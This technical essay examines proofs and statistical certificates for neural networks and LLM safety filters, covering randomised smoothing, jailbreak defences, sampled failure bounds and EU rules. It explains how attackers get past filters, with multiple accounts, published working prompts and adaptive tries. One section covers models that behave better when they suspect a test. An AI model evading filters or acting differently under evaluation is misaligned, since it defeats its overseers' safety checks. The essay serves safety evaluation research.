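Testing could not have given the same assurance. Trying every combination of 1,000 values per input would take 10¹⁵ tests, or about 32 years at a million tests a second, and would still leave gaps between the values. The proof covers those gaps, but it applies only to the network's advice. It doesn't show that the sensors measured the distance correctly, or that the list of properties includes every kind of bad advice.

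### How a proof covers every input

These networks are built from units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we knew which units were positive, the network would reduce to a weighted sum, which is easy to check. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Verification tools avoid checking them all by calculating rough limits first and splitting the problem only where the limits are too loose.

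To prove that the tiny network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is never negative for x between 0 and 2, we can start by bounding each term. The first lies between 0 and 2, and the second between 0 and 1. Taken separately, these bounds allow y to be as low as −1, so the proof fails. It succeeds if we split the range at x = 1. Up to 1, the second term is always zero, so y is at least 0. From 1 upwards, the first term is at least 1 and the second at most 1, so y is again at least 0. Together, these two calculations prove the property for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

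### The state of the tools in 2026

An annual competition shows which networks researchers now try to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 3,618 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The problems still include the ACAS Xu networks, nine years after Reluplex. The table gives a selection.

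| Task | Type of network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | Fully connected | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | Fully connected | 13,000 | 5 |
| Recognising small pictures | Vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Recognising small pictures | Residual | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Generating camera images | Convolutional and transformer | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
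| Recognising photographs | Convolutional | 138 million | 150,000 |

The organisers set these problems, but the tools didn't necessarily solve them all. A tool scores nothing on a problem it can't decide within the time limit, which averages 20 minutes for the largest network and less than two minutes for ACAS Xu.

The number of parameters is also only a rough guide to difficulty. The image generators are far larger than the ACAS Xu networks, but they too have just five inputs that can vary. Language models have many parameters and many inputs that can vary. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the toxicity filters that Kezins and colleagues studied, has about two million times as many parameters as the sentence classifier in the competition.

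A proof also depends on the tool being correct. A wrong answer in the competition loses a tool as many points as 15 right answers earn, and one set of problems exists only to catch faulty tools. Rounding causes trouble even for a correct tool, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic, while real computers round their results. Until the organisers tightened their rules on this in 2026, two tools could give opposite answers near a boundary and both count as right.

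Some tools also give answers that are not worst-case proofs. Ladner and colleagues describe one that switches to conformal prediction for larger networks, where it gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Another reports that a property holds when its search finds no violation, and its developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". A reader who sees only the word "verified" could mistake these answers for proofs.

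### A radius from random noise

Randomised smoothing, which labels a picture by a vote among noisy copies of it, gives a worst-case guarantee without looking inside the network, so it works for much larger ones. Cohen and colleagues proved this formula for the radius within which no change to the picture can alter the label:

> R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each value in the picture, and p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. This form of the formula requires p to be above one half.

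Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, derive the result by asking how badly the classifier could behave, given p. The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the picture. In the worst case, all the wrong answers lie beyond a flat boundary at a distance of σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the centre. If an attacker moves the picture a distance d straight towards the boundary, the share of copies with the right label falls to

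> Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

This share reaches one half when d equals R, the distance at which the centre of the cloud touches the boundary. The real classifier may be much more robust, but the certification doesn't depend on whether it is.

The certifier has to estimate p by sampling. Suppose σ is 0.5 and 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label. The zero-failure bound then gives p of at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, so R is about 1.23. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, R rises only to about 1.91.

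The radius is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. Within a radius of 1.23, an attacker could turn one value in a 256 by 256 colour picture from fully dark to fully bright, or shift every value by about 0.7 of a step on the usual 255-step brightness scale. The guarantee holds for every picture in this neighbourhood, but the neighbourhood is very small.

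A tester can combine certified radii with a coverage claim. Suppose 3,000 pictures, drawn at random from some source, all have a certified radius of at least 1. The tester can then say with 95% confidence that at least 99.9% of pictures from that source withstand every change smaller than 1. This guarantee covers the worst-case change to each picture, but only for that percentage of pictures. False certificates barely affect the result, because even a few would be expected only if many pictures were fragile.

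### Word substitutions

Chen and colleagues add noise to text by randomly hiding or replacing tokens, which are words or parts of words, because text has no brightness to adjust as an image does. Their filter is a language model instructed to label each request safe or unsafe. It labels many noisy copies of a request, and the smoothed filter blocks the request if the share labelled unsafe is above a threshold.

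The calculation is simplest when the noise hides each token with probability β. Suppose an attacker replaces d tokens. The chance that the noise hides all of them is β^d, and when it does, the filter can't tell the altered request from the original. In the worst case, the filter is wrong whenever it can see any of the replacements. If the share of unsafe labels was p before the attack, then:

> share of unsafe labels after the attack ≥ p − (1 − β^d)

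With β = 0.1 and a perfect p of 1, the guaranteed share is 0.1 after one replacement, 0.01 after two and 0.0001 after four. A useful certificate therefore needs a very low threshold. Chen and colleagues chose 0.000046, so the filter blocks a request if more than about 1 in 22,000 noisy copies looks unsafe. When they raised the threshold to 0.1, the average number of replacements they could certify fell to zero.

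Using such a low threshold takes a lot of computation. At the edge of the guarantee, only about 1 in 22,000 copies of an altered request might get an unsafe label, so an operator would need about 65,000 copies to have a 95% chance of seeing one. A service with ten million requests a day would have to run the filter 650 billion times a day. The threshold could also cause false alarms. Chen and colleagues tuned it on harmless prompts, but they note that this doesn't provide an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate.

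When the noise replaced tokens at random, the average certified radius was 2.02 replacements for a filter based on GPT-4o and 1.54 for one based on Llama-3-8B. The certificates cover replacements anywhere in the request, but not insertions or deletions.

Certifying a filter against even two replacements is useful, because only a certificate can show that no attack of a given kind will succeed. Testing the filter with attacks can reveal a weakness, but a failed attack proves little. Chen and colleagues also tested several defences with an automated search that had full access to the system. The search defeated nearly all the defences that didn't use randomness. Those with random noise appeared to hold for 62% to 88% of prompts, but the researchers think these figures are too high, because noise can keep a search from finding weaknesses that exist.

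### Fifty certificates at once

For each version of the filter, Chen and colleagues drew a million noisy copies of each of 50 harmful prompts. They then calculated a lower bound on p for each prompt, with 99% confidence. The experiments took about two weeks on eight specialised graphics processors.

The 99% applies to each prompt separately, as they state. A reader who wants all 50 certificates for one filter to be correct has to add up the chances of error. This is the union bound, under which the chance that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their individual chances:

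> chance of at least one false bound ≤ 50 × 1% = 50%

The assured confidence for all 50 together is therefore only 50%. If the errors are independent, it is about 60%, since 0.99⁵⁰ is 0.605.

This could easily be fixed by using 99.98% confidence for each prompt, which would give 99% for all 50. With a million copies, the bounds should hardly change, since Chen and colleagues found that cutting the number of copies to 100,000 left the average radius unchanged to two decimal places. The larger limitation is that there are only 50 prompts. The filter detected all 50 before any alteration, but that only supports a claim, at 95% confidence, that it would detect at least about 94% of similar prompts.

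### Limits on an answer, whatever the prompt

Another approach is to certify a language model's outputs instead of its inputs. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) consider chatbots with a narrow purpose, such as answering health questions. They aim to limit, for every possible prompt, the chance that such a chatbot answers on another topic, such as tax fraud.

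They use two models. A general language model proposes an answer, and a much smaller guide model, trained only on text about the permitted topic, estimates how likely that answer is as a piece of such text. The system accepts the answer only if the general model's probability for it is not too many times higher than the guide's. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times, and then declines to respond. For an answer y of N tokens, the guarantee is:

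> probability of y, for every prompt ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

G(y) is the probability the guide assigns to y, and k sets how many times higher the general model's probability may be. The guarantee holds because the system can return y only if the general model's probability for it is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), and the general model generates at most T candidates. The guide doesn't receive the prompt, so an attacker can't influence G(y).

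For example, if k is 3 and T is 1, the limit allows a factor of 8 per token. If the guide gives each token of a 20-token answer about tax fraud a probability of 0.01, the limit is 0.08²⁰, or about 10⁻²². If it gives each token of a health answer a probability of 0.2, the limit is above 1, so it doesn't restrict the answer.

This is a worst-case guarantee over all prompts, so it doesn't require describing the ones an attacker might try. But nobody can list every forbidden answer, so Emde and colleagues use a finite dataset of off-topic answers. The limit they report is the highest among those examples.

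The limit also applies to only one exact answer at a time. Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about 10⁻⁹ for a system that handles ten requests a second and whose operator can tolerate one off-topic answer a year. But if the forbidden answer can be worded in a million ways, each with that limit, their combined probability could be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would allow more than 300,000 off-topic answers a year. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that calculating the total over all forbidden answers is impractical.

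This kind of certificate suits a chatbot that should stay on one topic. It protects much less against harmful answers on the permitted topic, such as one recommending a dangerous dose of medicine, because the guide might assign that answer a fairly high probability.

### An assumption about fragile attacks

SmoothLLM, a 2023 defence, relies on many automatically generated attacks failing after small changes. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, runs the language model on every copy and follows the majority. Its original certificate assumed that an attack string always fails once at least k of its characters have changed.

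Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that this assumption rarely holds. They tested two language models, each with about 7 billion parameters. As they changed more characters, the attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate didn't drop to zero. In one case, the fitted curve levelled off at 1.3%. They therefore replace "always fails" with "fails with probability at least 1 − ε" and estimate ε from the measured success rates. The chance that one altered copy stops the attack is then

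> α ≥ (1 − ε) × probability that at least k changes fall in the attack string

In their example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string, and the defence changes 24. They set k at 6 and ε at 5%. The chance that at least six changes fall in the attack string is 97.8%, so α is at least 93%. With ten copies, of which five must stop the attack, the formula gives a success rate of about 99.998%, above the target of 95%.

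That figure is only as reliable as the estimate of ε. Kumarappan and Mehrotra define ε for a single attack string but estimate it from a whole collection. Suppose 5% of the strings survive almost any change and the rest survive none. The average is still 5%, but voting no longer helps, because a resilient string succeeds on nearly every copy. The defence would then stop about 95% of the strings, and an attacker who found one of the others could keep using it. A few resilient strings could also explain why the attack success rate levels off above zero.

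The revised assumption is still an improvement because people can test it, but it changes what the certificate covers. The original certificate guaranteed that the defence would stop any attack fragile enough to meet its assumption. The new one is closer to a coverage claim about known attacks on two fairly small models, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that their curves may not apply elsewhere.

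### Small edits and harmful requests

Even a certificate with no such assumption can cover the wrong set of texts, because the size of an edit doesn't determine how much the meaning changes. If replacing one word makes a harmful request harmless, a filter that blocks the request with a certified radius of one replacement must also block the harmless version. An equally harmful translation lies far outside the radius, so the certificate doesn't cover it.

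The harmless variants limit how large a useful radius can be. If the harmful meaning depends on K tokens, changing those K can remove it, so a filter that judges every request correctly can have a radius of at most K − 1. Chen and colleagues estimated K by hand for their 50 prompts, and K − 1 averaged 2.12. The GPT-4o filter's radius already averages 2.02, so a much larger one would mostly guarantee that the filter blocks harmless requests.

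Reworded requests would remain a problem even at the largest useful radius. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a 15-token request has more than 260 billion variants with exactly two tokens replaced. The certificate covers all of these variants, nearly all of which are nonsense, but leaves out most of the ways a person might rephrase the request.

A second experiment by Chen and colleagues shows that a larger radius does not necessarily mean a safer filter. They applied noise only after the first ten tokens of each request. Increasing the noise raised the average radius for the Llama-3-8B filter from 3.72 replacements to 11.47. When the noise affected every token after the tenth, the radius became infinite because the filter's decision depended only on the first ten. Chen and colleagues warn that such a result can be misleading, since a few added words may change what a request means.

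The ACAS Xu proofs cover a range of distances, angles and speeds, which are the encounters that engineers care about. For language, a person can exactly define a set of small edits and loosely describe harmful requests, but nobody has found an exact definition that covers harmful requests. Faster tools would let engineers prove more about the small edits, but that set would be no closer to matching the harmful requests.

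### Narrow properties of ordinary code

Worst-case proofs are still useful for some properties that are narrow enough to define exactly, and these proofs are becoming much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for a long time.

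EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs about ordinary code, not neural networks. The proofs build on fuzzing, a kind of test in which a small program feeds a library varied inputs to see whether it crashes. For 239 of these test programs, they rule out crashes and memory errors for every input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could cover a noticeable share of them.

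This works because "does not crash" has an exact meaning that doesn't depend on what the input is about. But the guarantee applies only to a model of one type of processor and operating system, and it doesn't show that a library gives the right answers. An image library that turned every picture into a blank page could pass. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and how to model the system. They work for a company that sells verification, but the example of these libraries supports their argument.

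The most promising targets for proof, both for AI developers and for those who propose to require proofs for advanced AI, are therefore the ordinary programs around a model. A developer could prove that the code running a content filter never crashes, that it passes every request to the filter, and that no request reaches the language model until its score has been compared with the threshold. Those proofs would rule out some serious failures, including a safeguard that stops working without anyone noticing. A learned network would still produce the score, so the developer would have to run tests to estimate how often the score is wrong.

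## Failure bounds for language models from sampled prompts

Most certificates for language models are statistical because nobody can define harmful requests exactly enough for a proof. A tester randomly samples prompts, answers or whole conversations, counts the harmful results and calculates a bound on the failure rate. The meaning of the bound depends on which of these the tester samples.

### Many answers to one prompt

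Nazeri and colleagues fix the prompt, so only the model's choice of words is random. They treat all possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds one token. The model gives every branch a probability, and an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities along its path. Their program explores the branches that look most likely to lead to harm and adds up the probabilities of the paths that reach harmful text. Unexplored paths can only increase this total, so it is a proven lower bound on the chance of a harmful answer and needs no confidence level. The bound still holds if the program explores the wrong branches, but it is weaker.

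In one test, researchers asked a small Llama model how to make an explosive and counted an answer as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, their method gave a lower bound of about 1 in 2.4 million on the rate of harmful answers. Ordinary sampling with the same budget, which was enough for roughly 70 short answers, produced no harmful answers and gave an upper bound of 5.2%. The true rate could be anywhere between these bounds, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

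*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the chance of a violation from above and below. Its program always extends the most probable unfinished answer, whether or not it looks harmful. At any point, the probabilities of acceptable, violating and unresolved answers sum to 1. If they are 0.65, 0.15 and 0.20, the chance of a violation is at least 15% and at most 35%. Both limits are exact, and they move closer together as the search continues.

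A prompt counts as "risky" if the chance of a violation is above 10%, "safe" if it is at most 10%, and "open" if the bounds are too loose to tell. On prompts designed to produce toxic text, the method identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a program that sampled complete answers, while using less than a quarter of the computation. Sampling wastes computation here because it keeps drawing the same likely answers.

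The exact limits apply only to one setting of the model's randomness and to answers of at most 16 or 32 tokens, because the tree grows too fast for longer answers. The definition of "safe" is also lenient, since it allows a prompt to produce a violation one time in ten.

### Drawing the prompts as well

To say something about more than one prompt, Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts for each of three tasks and calculated exact limits for each prompt. They then put a 95% confidence interval (the Clopper-Pearson interval) around the share that were risky. One task tested whether a model would complete a person's name with an email address from a leaked collection. For each of the five models, at least 42% of the prompts in that task's distribution were risky. (The paper's introduction gives 42% for every task, but its own results for toxicity include a model with a lower bound of 14%.)

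Each distribution combines 32 or 50 basic requests with 100 to 200 adversarial instructions, such as a persona that ignores the rules. The 42% therefore applies to several thousand prompts that the researchers built, all equally likely to be sampled. It does not measure how often real users write such prompts.

Wadhwa and colleagues count unresolved prompts as not risky, so only the lower end of their interval is a valid bound on the true share of risky prompts. On insecure code, for example, the smallest model had 103 risky prompts, 54 safe ones and 143 unresolved ones, so the risky share of that sample could be anywhere from 34% to 82%.

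Conversations are harder to sample than single prompts, because each answer affects what comes next. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) certify conversations with a method called C3LLM. For each of 68 harmful goals in chemistry, biology and cybercrime, they had language models write 100 milder questions on related subjects. A goal involving explosives might lead to questions about Alfred Nobel. They then built a graph for each goal by linking questions that were similar in meaning but not near-duplicates.

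They then drew conversations from the graph in four ways:

- choosing questions at random, with a 20% chance of adding a known jailbreak (a text meant to defeat safety training) before each one
- following links from question to question
- following links to a final question close to the harmful goal
- moving towards the goal after each answer and away from it after each refusal

GPT-4o judged the answers in 50 conversations for each goal and method, and its judgments were used to calculate a 95% interval for the chance of a harmful answer. The highest result was for DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, using random questions with jailbreaks. Its median interval across the 40 goals was 72% to 94%, which corresponds to 42 or 43 harmful conversations out of 50. For paths through the graph, the same model's median lower limits were between 47% and 54%.

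Claude Sonnet 4 showed the opposite pattern. Its median lower limit on cybercrime was 3% for random questions with jailbreaks and 20% for paths that ended near the goal. Both limits are statistically correct, but a tester who used only the random questions would have reported a much safer model.

The fourth method shows that a distribution can include an attacker who reacts to refusals, as long as the attacker follows a fixed rule. The certificate then covers only that rule.

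### Filters and judges with certified error rates

Three methods from 2026 certify a safeguard around the model. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau et al., 2026) starts with a general-purpose language model instructed to act as a filter. Such a filter often gives only a yes or no, so the developer has no score on which to set a threshold and has to adjust the wording of the instructions instead.

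The simpler method writes 20 sets of filter instructions, tests them all on separate labelled examples and keeps those whose upper bound on missed attacks is below a target. It divides the permitted error among the 20 tests because one of 20 bad filters could easily pass by luck. A second method uses the certification results to rewrite the instructions. This would normally adapt the instructions to the test examples and invalidate the statistics, so the method releases only limited, rounded information about the results.

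In every case where a filter against prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) was certified, its miss rate on new test data stayed within the target of 10%, 20% or 30%. Under the strictest targets, filters blocked many harmless inputs. On one dataset, a filter based on GPT-4o-mini missed 2% of attacks but blocked 42% of harmless inputs.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, certify models that judge whether an answer is safe, and they use the same examples for training and certification. To limit the number of networks that training could have produced, they keep an existing judge fixed and train only a tiny adjustment to it, which in one case takes 80 bits to write down. There are 2⁸⁰ such adjustments, and the natural logarithm of that number is only 55. Under the simple learning-theory bound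 for a choice among N networks, the extra allowance for error with 300,000 examples is about one percentage point. With 792 examples, it is about 19 points. (Their actual formula is tighter.)

On BeaverTails, a collection of about 300,000 labelled answers, the most compact adjustments had certified error rates of 17% to 23%. These figures combine missed harm with false alarms. If half of the examples are harmful, a judge with an error rate of 20% could miss 40% of the harmful answers and raise no false alarms. The certificate also requires that the original judge never saw the certification examples, but it may have seen them if they come from a public dataset.

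In *C-SafeGen*, Kang, Chen and Li (2026) use a guard model to check each statement in an answer as it is completed. If the guard flags a statement as unsafe, the system goes back and writes another. The certificate gives an upper bound on the average risk of the finished answers, where risk is the guard model's own estimate that an answer is unsafe. If the guard doesn't detect some kind of harm, that harm stays in the answer and the bound doesn't account for it. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certification depends heavily on the quality of the guard model.

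### Grounds for refusal and grounds for approval

The table lists what each method draws at random and what a deployer would have to assume to apply its figure to real use.

| Certificate | Drawn at random | Assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Nazeri and colleagues, one prompt | The model's words | The oracle is right, and later words can't undo harm |
| Wadhwa and colleagues, 300 prompts | Prompts | Real prompts resemble the constructed ones |
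| Wang and colleagues | Conversations | Users choose questions by the same rule, and GPT-4o judges correctly |
| Jawad and colleagues | Labelled inputs | Future inputs come from the same source, and attackers don't adapt |
| Lamb and colleagues | Prompts and answers | The answering model, its settings and its users' prompts stay the same |
| Kang and colleagues | Prompts and answers | The guard model recognises harm, and prompts don't change |

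These assumptions matter much more for approving a system than for refusing it. Let w be the share of real use that matches the certified distribution, and suppose the certificate puts the failure rate there between L and U. Nothing is known about the rest of real use, so its failure rate could be anything from 0 to 1. Therefore:

> w × L ≤ real failure rate ≤ w × U + (1 − w)

Suppose a model fails on at least 40% of a certain kind of request, and that kind makes up 1% of real use. The overall failure rate is then at least 0.4%, however well the model handles everything else. Now suppose a filter fails on at most 1% of the kinds of requests its certificate covers, and these make up 90% of real use. Its overall failure rate could still be as high as 10.9%, because it might fail on all of the other 10%. If the share of real use that the certificate covers is unknown, the upper limit is 100%.

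A regulator could avoid w with a rule about individual prompts, for example that no known prompt may produce instructions for violence more than once in a million answers. One proven lower bound above that rate would be enough to refuse certification, even if no user has ever written the prompt. Nazeri and colleagues obtained a bound of about 1 in 750,000 for a question about robbing a bank, which would break such a rule. Their bound of 1 in 2.4 million for the explosive wouldn't break it, but that is no reason to approve the model, since the true rate could be thousands of times higher. Wadhwa and colleagues likewise criticize one-sided bounds because such bounds can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe.

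Small samples also make it easier to show that a model is unsafe than that it is safe. For Amazon's Nova Premier, random questions about cybercrime typically produced no harmful conversations in 50, which supports an upper limit no lower than 7% on the rate of harmful conversations. But 42 harmful conversations out of 50 are ample evidence against a model.

A lower bound still depends on the oracle. When Nazeri and colleagues asked for software to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, some of the answers the oracle labelled harmful warned that this was illegal and then named a common networking package. The proven bound is on the chance of naming the package, which a reasonable person might not call harm. But the search also produces the answers, so someone can read them before refusing approval. An upper bound can't be checked this way, because a harmful answer that the oracle misses looks the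 same as a safe one.

### Forecasts beyond the sample

Some researchers estimate failure rates too low for their tests to reveal directly. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simple version of this problem by estimating how often a particular token is a small language model's top choice when the input is random text. They compared searching for inputs that produce the token with fitting a curve to the model's internal scores. Both methods did better than plain sampling, and searching did best.

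A later test in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) was less favourable to the search. It used the same kind of small models and 256 tokens whose true rates were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The search often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and so estimated their rates as zero. Curve fitting never gave zero, but it overestimated the rates, especially the lowest ones. Parulekar and Liu also point out that Wu and Hilton had used the true answers to adjust each method's estimates before comparing them, which nobody could do in practice.

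Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If a token's score has to pass nine levels, and one in ten cases at each level reaches the next, the overall probability is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. The program estimates each step from a modest sample, then discards the cases that fell short and makes varied copies of the rest. It varies the copies in the model's internal representations, so the estimate relies on a distribution fitted to those representations, much as the toxicity certificate does. The method was less biased than curve fitting, but its errors varied more from token to token. If underestimates are much worse than overestimates, as they usually are in safety work, the more biased method, curve fitting, can be the better choice.

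Even the true rates are uncertain at this level. They come from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs, so a token with a rate of one in a billion appeared only about four times.

Jones and colleagues forecast harmful behaviour in much larger models. For each query, they measure the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour. Most of the risk comes from the few queries where that chance is highest, so they ask how the highest value grows with the number of queries. They fit an extreme-value curve, of the same Gumbel family that timing engineers use, to the ten highest values. If Q(n) is the expected highest chance among n queries, the curve implies

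> log(1/Q(n)) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k come from the fit. Suppose the tenth-highest chance among 1,000 queries is 10⁻⁶ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, for queries that are ten times rarer. If that continues, the highest chance among 10,000 queries has an exponent of 2.67, which is about 0.2%. Among 100,000 queries it is about 1.7%.

They tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. Forecasts from a simpler curve fitted to all the queries were too low 72% of the time.

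The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. A developer with a single forecast can't tell whether it is among that 28%.

Most of these tests measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate. In a smaller test with complete answers, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether some query's chance of success would exceed one half. That is useful as an early warning but much weaker as grounds for approval, especially since Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. They also assumed that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, though they note that real adversaries may adapt.

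### An attacker with 22 tries

An attacker looks for requests that get through, rather than drawing them from the certified distribution. Suppose a filter misses only one harmful request in a million, but misses every one written in a language the attacker speaks. The attacker's first try in that language succeeds. If the filter instead misses one in ten, with no predictable pattern, the attacker has to keep guessing. The attacker's chance of success therefore depends on how hard the missed requests are to find, which their share of the distribution doesn't measure.

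Unguided guessing is a useful minimum, and it already works well against 90% coverage. If the tries are independent and each gets through with probability 0.1:

> chance of at least one success in 22 tries = 1 − 0.9²² ≈ 90%

Under the zero-failure bound, it takes 22 tests without a failure to support 90% coverage at 90% confidence. A certificate based on this bound gives little reassurance against an attacker who can make as many attempts as the tester did. For example, a filter that passes 3,000 tests without a failure could still miss 1 request in 1,000, and at that rate an attacker with 3,000 independent tries would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

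Real attempts aren't independent, however, and Jawad and colleagues measured the difference by giving an attacker up to 100 queries for each attack. Their strictest filter based on GPT-4o-mini missed 2% of attacks on a single try. If tries were independent, it would have let 87% of attacks through within 100 tries, but it let through at most 7%. Apparently most attacks failed in nearly every version, and a few succeeded easily. Filters tuned for average performance did much worse, and one let through 80% of attacks after 40 tries.

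So the calculation with 22 tries can greatly overstate the danger from someone who keeps varying the same attack, and can understate the danger from someone who learns from each refusal or tries a different kind of attack. Jawad and colleagues treat the test as a check on robustness and exclude adaptive attackers from the certificate.

### Rate limits and account bans

A defender of coverage claims could reply that partial coverage is enough if it makes attacks difficult, because a filter doesn't work alone. An operator can also limit how many requests each account may send and ban accounts whose requests the filter keeps blocking. With 90% coverage, an attacker who guesses would have an average of nine requests blocked before the first success, and each block would alert the operator.

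The table shows the results of testing this for an attacker who guesses independently and wants a 90% chance of success. The third column gives results for 20 tries a day with no bans, and the last column for an operator that bans an account after three blocked requests.

| Coverage | Tries needed | Days for one account | Accounts needed with bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 2 | 8 |
| 99% | 230 | 12 | 77 |
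| 99.9% | 2,302 | 116 | 768 |

The reply fails at 90% coverage, because a serious attacker can easily open eight free accounts. At 99.9%, the attacker needs 768 accounts, so the reply is convincing if each one requires a verified identity or a payment. An attacker who can open accounts automatically may still get that many easily.

Bans also affect innocent users. If the filter wrongly flags 3% of harmless requests, as the Llama toxicity filter did in its small test, users would average three false flags per 100 harmless requests, and a ban after three flags would soon remove most regular users. The operator would need either a person to review each ban or a far lower false-alarm rate, which usually means missing more harmful requests.

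The larger weakness is that anyone who finds a request that gets past the filter can publish it, and others can then use it on their first try without triggering warnings. If the filter's weights are public, the attacker can do the whole search on a private computer, where rate limits and bans don't apply. The operator can block a published request after learning of it, so the speed of that response matters as much as the filter's original coverage.

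Coverage combined with account controls is therefore a reasonable defence against casual misuse and against harms that require many successes, such as mass spam, but a poor one where a single success is enough, as with instructions for a weapon. In either case, an operator who relies on attacks taking a lot of effort should pay skilled people to attack the complete system and record how many accounts and hours they need, because that effort can't be calculated from the coverage figure.

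### Models that suspect a test

Sampling also assumes that a model behaves the same way in testing as in use. This may not hold, because capable language models sometimes write during a test that they suspect they are being tested.

A model that suspects a test may still behave as it would in ordinary use, for example if it is equally suspicious there. But if suspicion does change its behaviour, a certificate could be much weaker than it appears. Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, never suspects one in real use, and passes 3,000 tests without a failure. If it suspected a test in 90% of them, only the other 300 provide evidence about its behaviour in use. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate then rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100, and this still assumes the 300 are a fair sample of real situations.

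Certificates for the behaviour of capable models are the most exposed to this problem. A small classifier with fixed weights gives the same text the same score whoever sends it. But some of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues depend on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would accept changes that temporarily shut it down, and a capable model could easily recognise these questions as a test.

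A model can recognise a test only if something distinguishes it from ordinary use, such as an artificial scenario or a missing detail. That difference violates the requirement that test inputs and real inputs follow the same distribution. For common tasks, a tester can remove the difference by drawing test inputs at random from real traffic. This doesn't work for rare and dangerous opportunities, such as a chance for the model to copy its own weights to another computer, because real examples are too scarce. The tester has to stage them, and the model may recognise the test from the staging.

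## What laws and proposals for frontier AI ask developers to show

No AI law in the European Union, California, New York or Illinois requires a worst-case guarantee from developers of advanced models, and none sets a maximum failure probability. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to setting one, by requiring developers of "high-risk" systems to test them against "probabilistic thresholds" that the developers choose in advance. By contrast, aviation authorities publish a maximum probability for catastrophic failures, and Britain's nuclear regulator does not accept claims that protection software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

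A deployer with a certificate for "90% coverage" therefore has no legal pass mark to compare it with. An auditor can compare it with little besides what the developer promised.

### "Appropriate" robustness in the EU

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems, such as programs that rank job applicants and AI components of medical devices, to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life. According to the European Union's *Article 15*, these requirements start on 2 December 2027 for systems that the AI Act lists by use, such as hiring tools, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

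Two phrases in the article sound like worst-case requirements. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and they must be resilient to outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses. Read literally, the second duty could cover every attempt by every attacker. But the article requires only technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", so a developer probably isn't in breach just because one input defeats its system. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions and the matching ones for general-purpose models. The method of measurement is also unsettled, since the article requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

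Developers must declare a system's accuracy levels and metrics in its instructions for use, and they could include a coverage claim there. Article 15 doesn't mention the input distribution behind such a claim, so an auditor would have to ask for it. The auditor would also need separate evidence of how the system performs against attackers.

### The EU code for general-purpose models

The models behind chatbots come under a different part of the Act. Their developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice, whose safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the people who led the drafting say they assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

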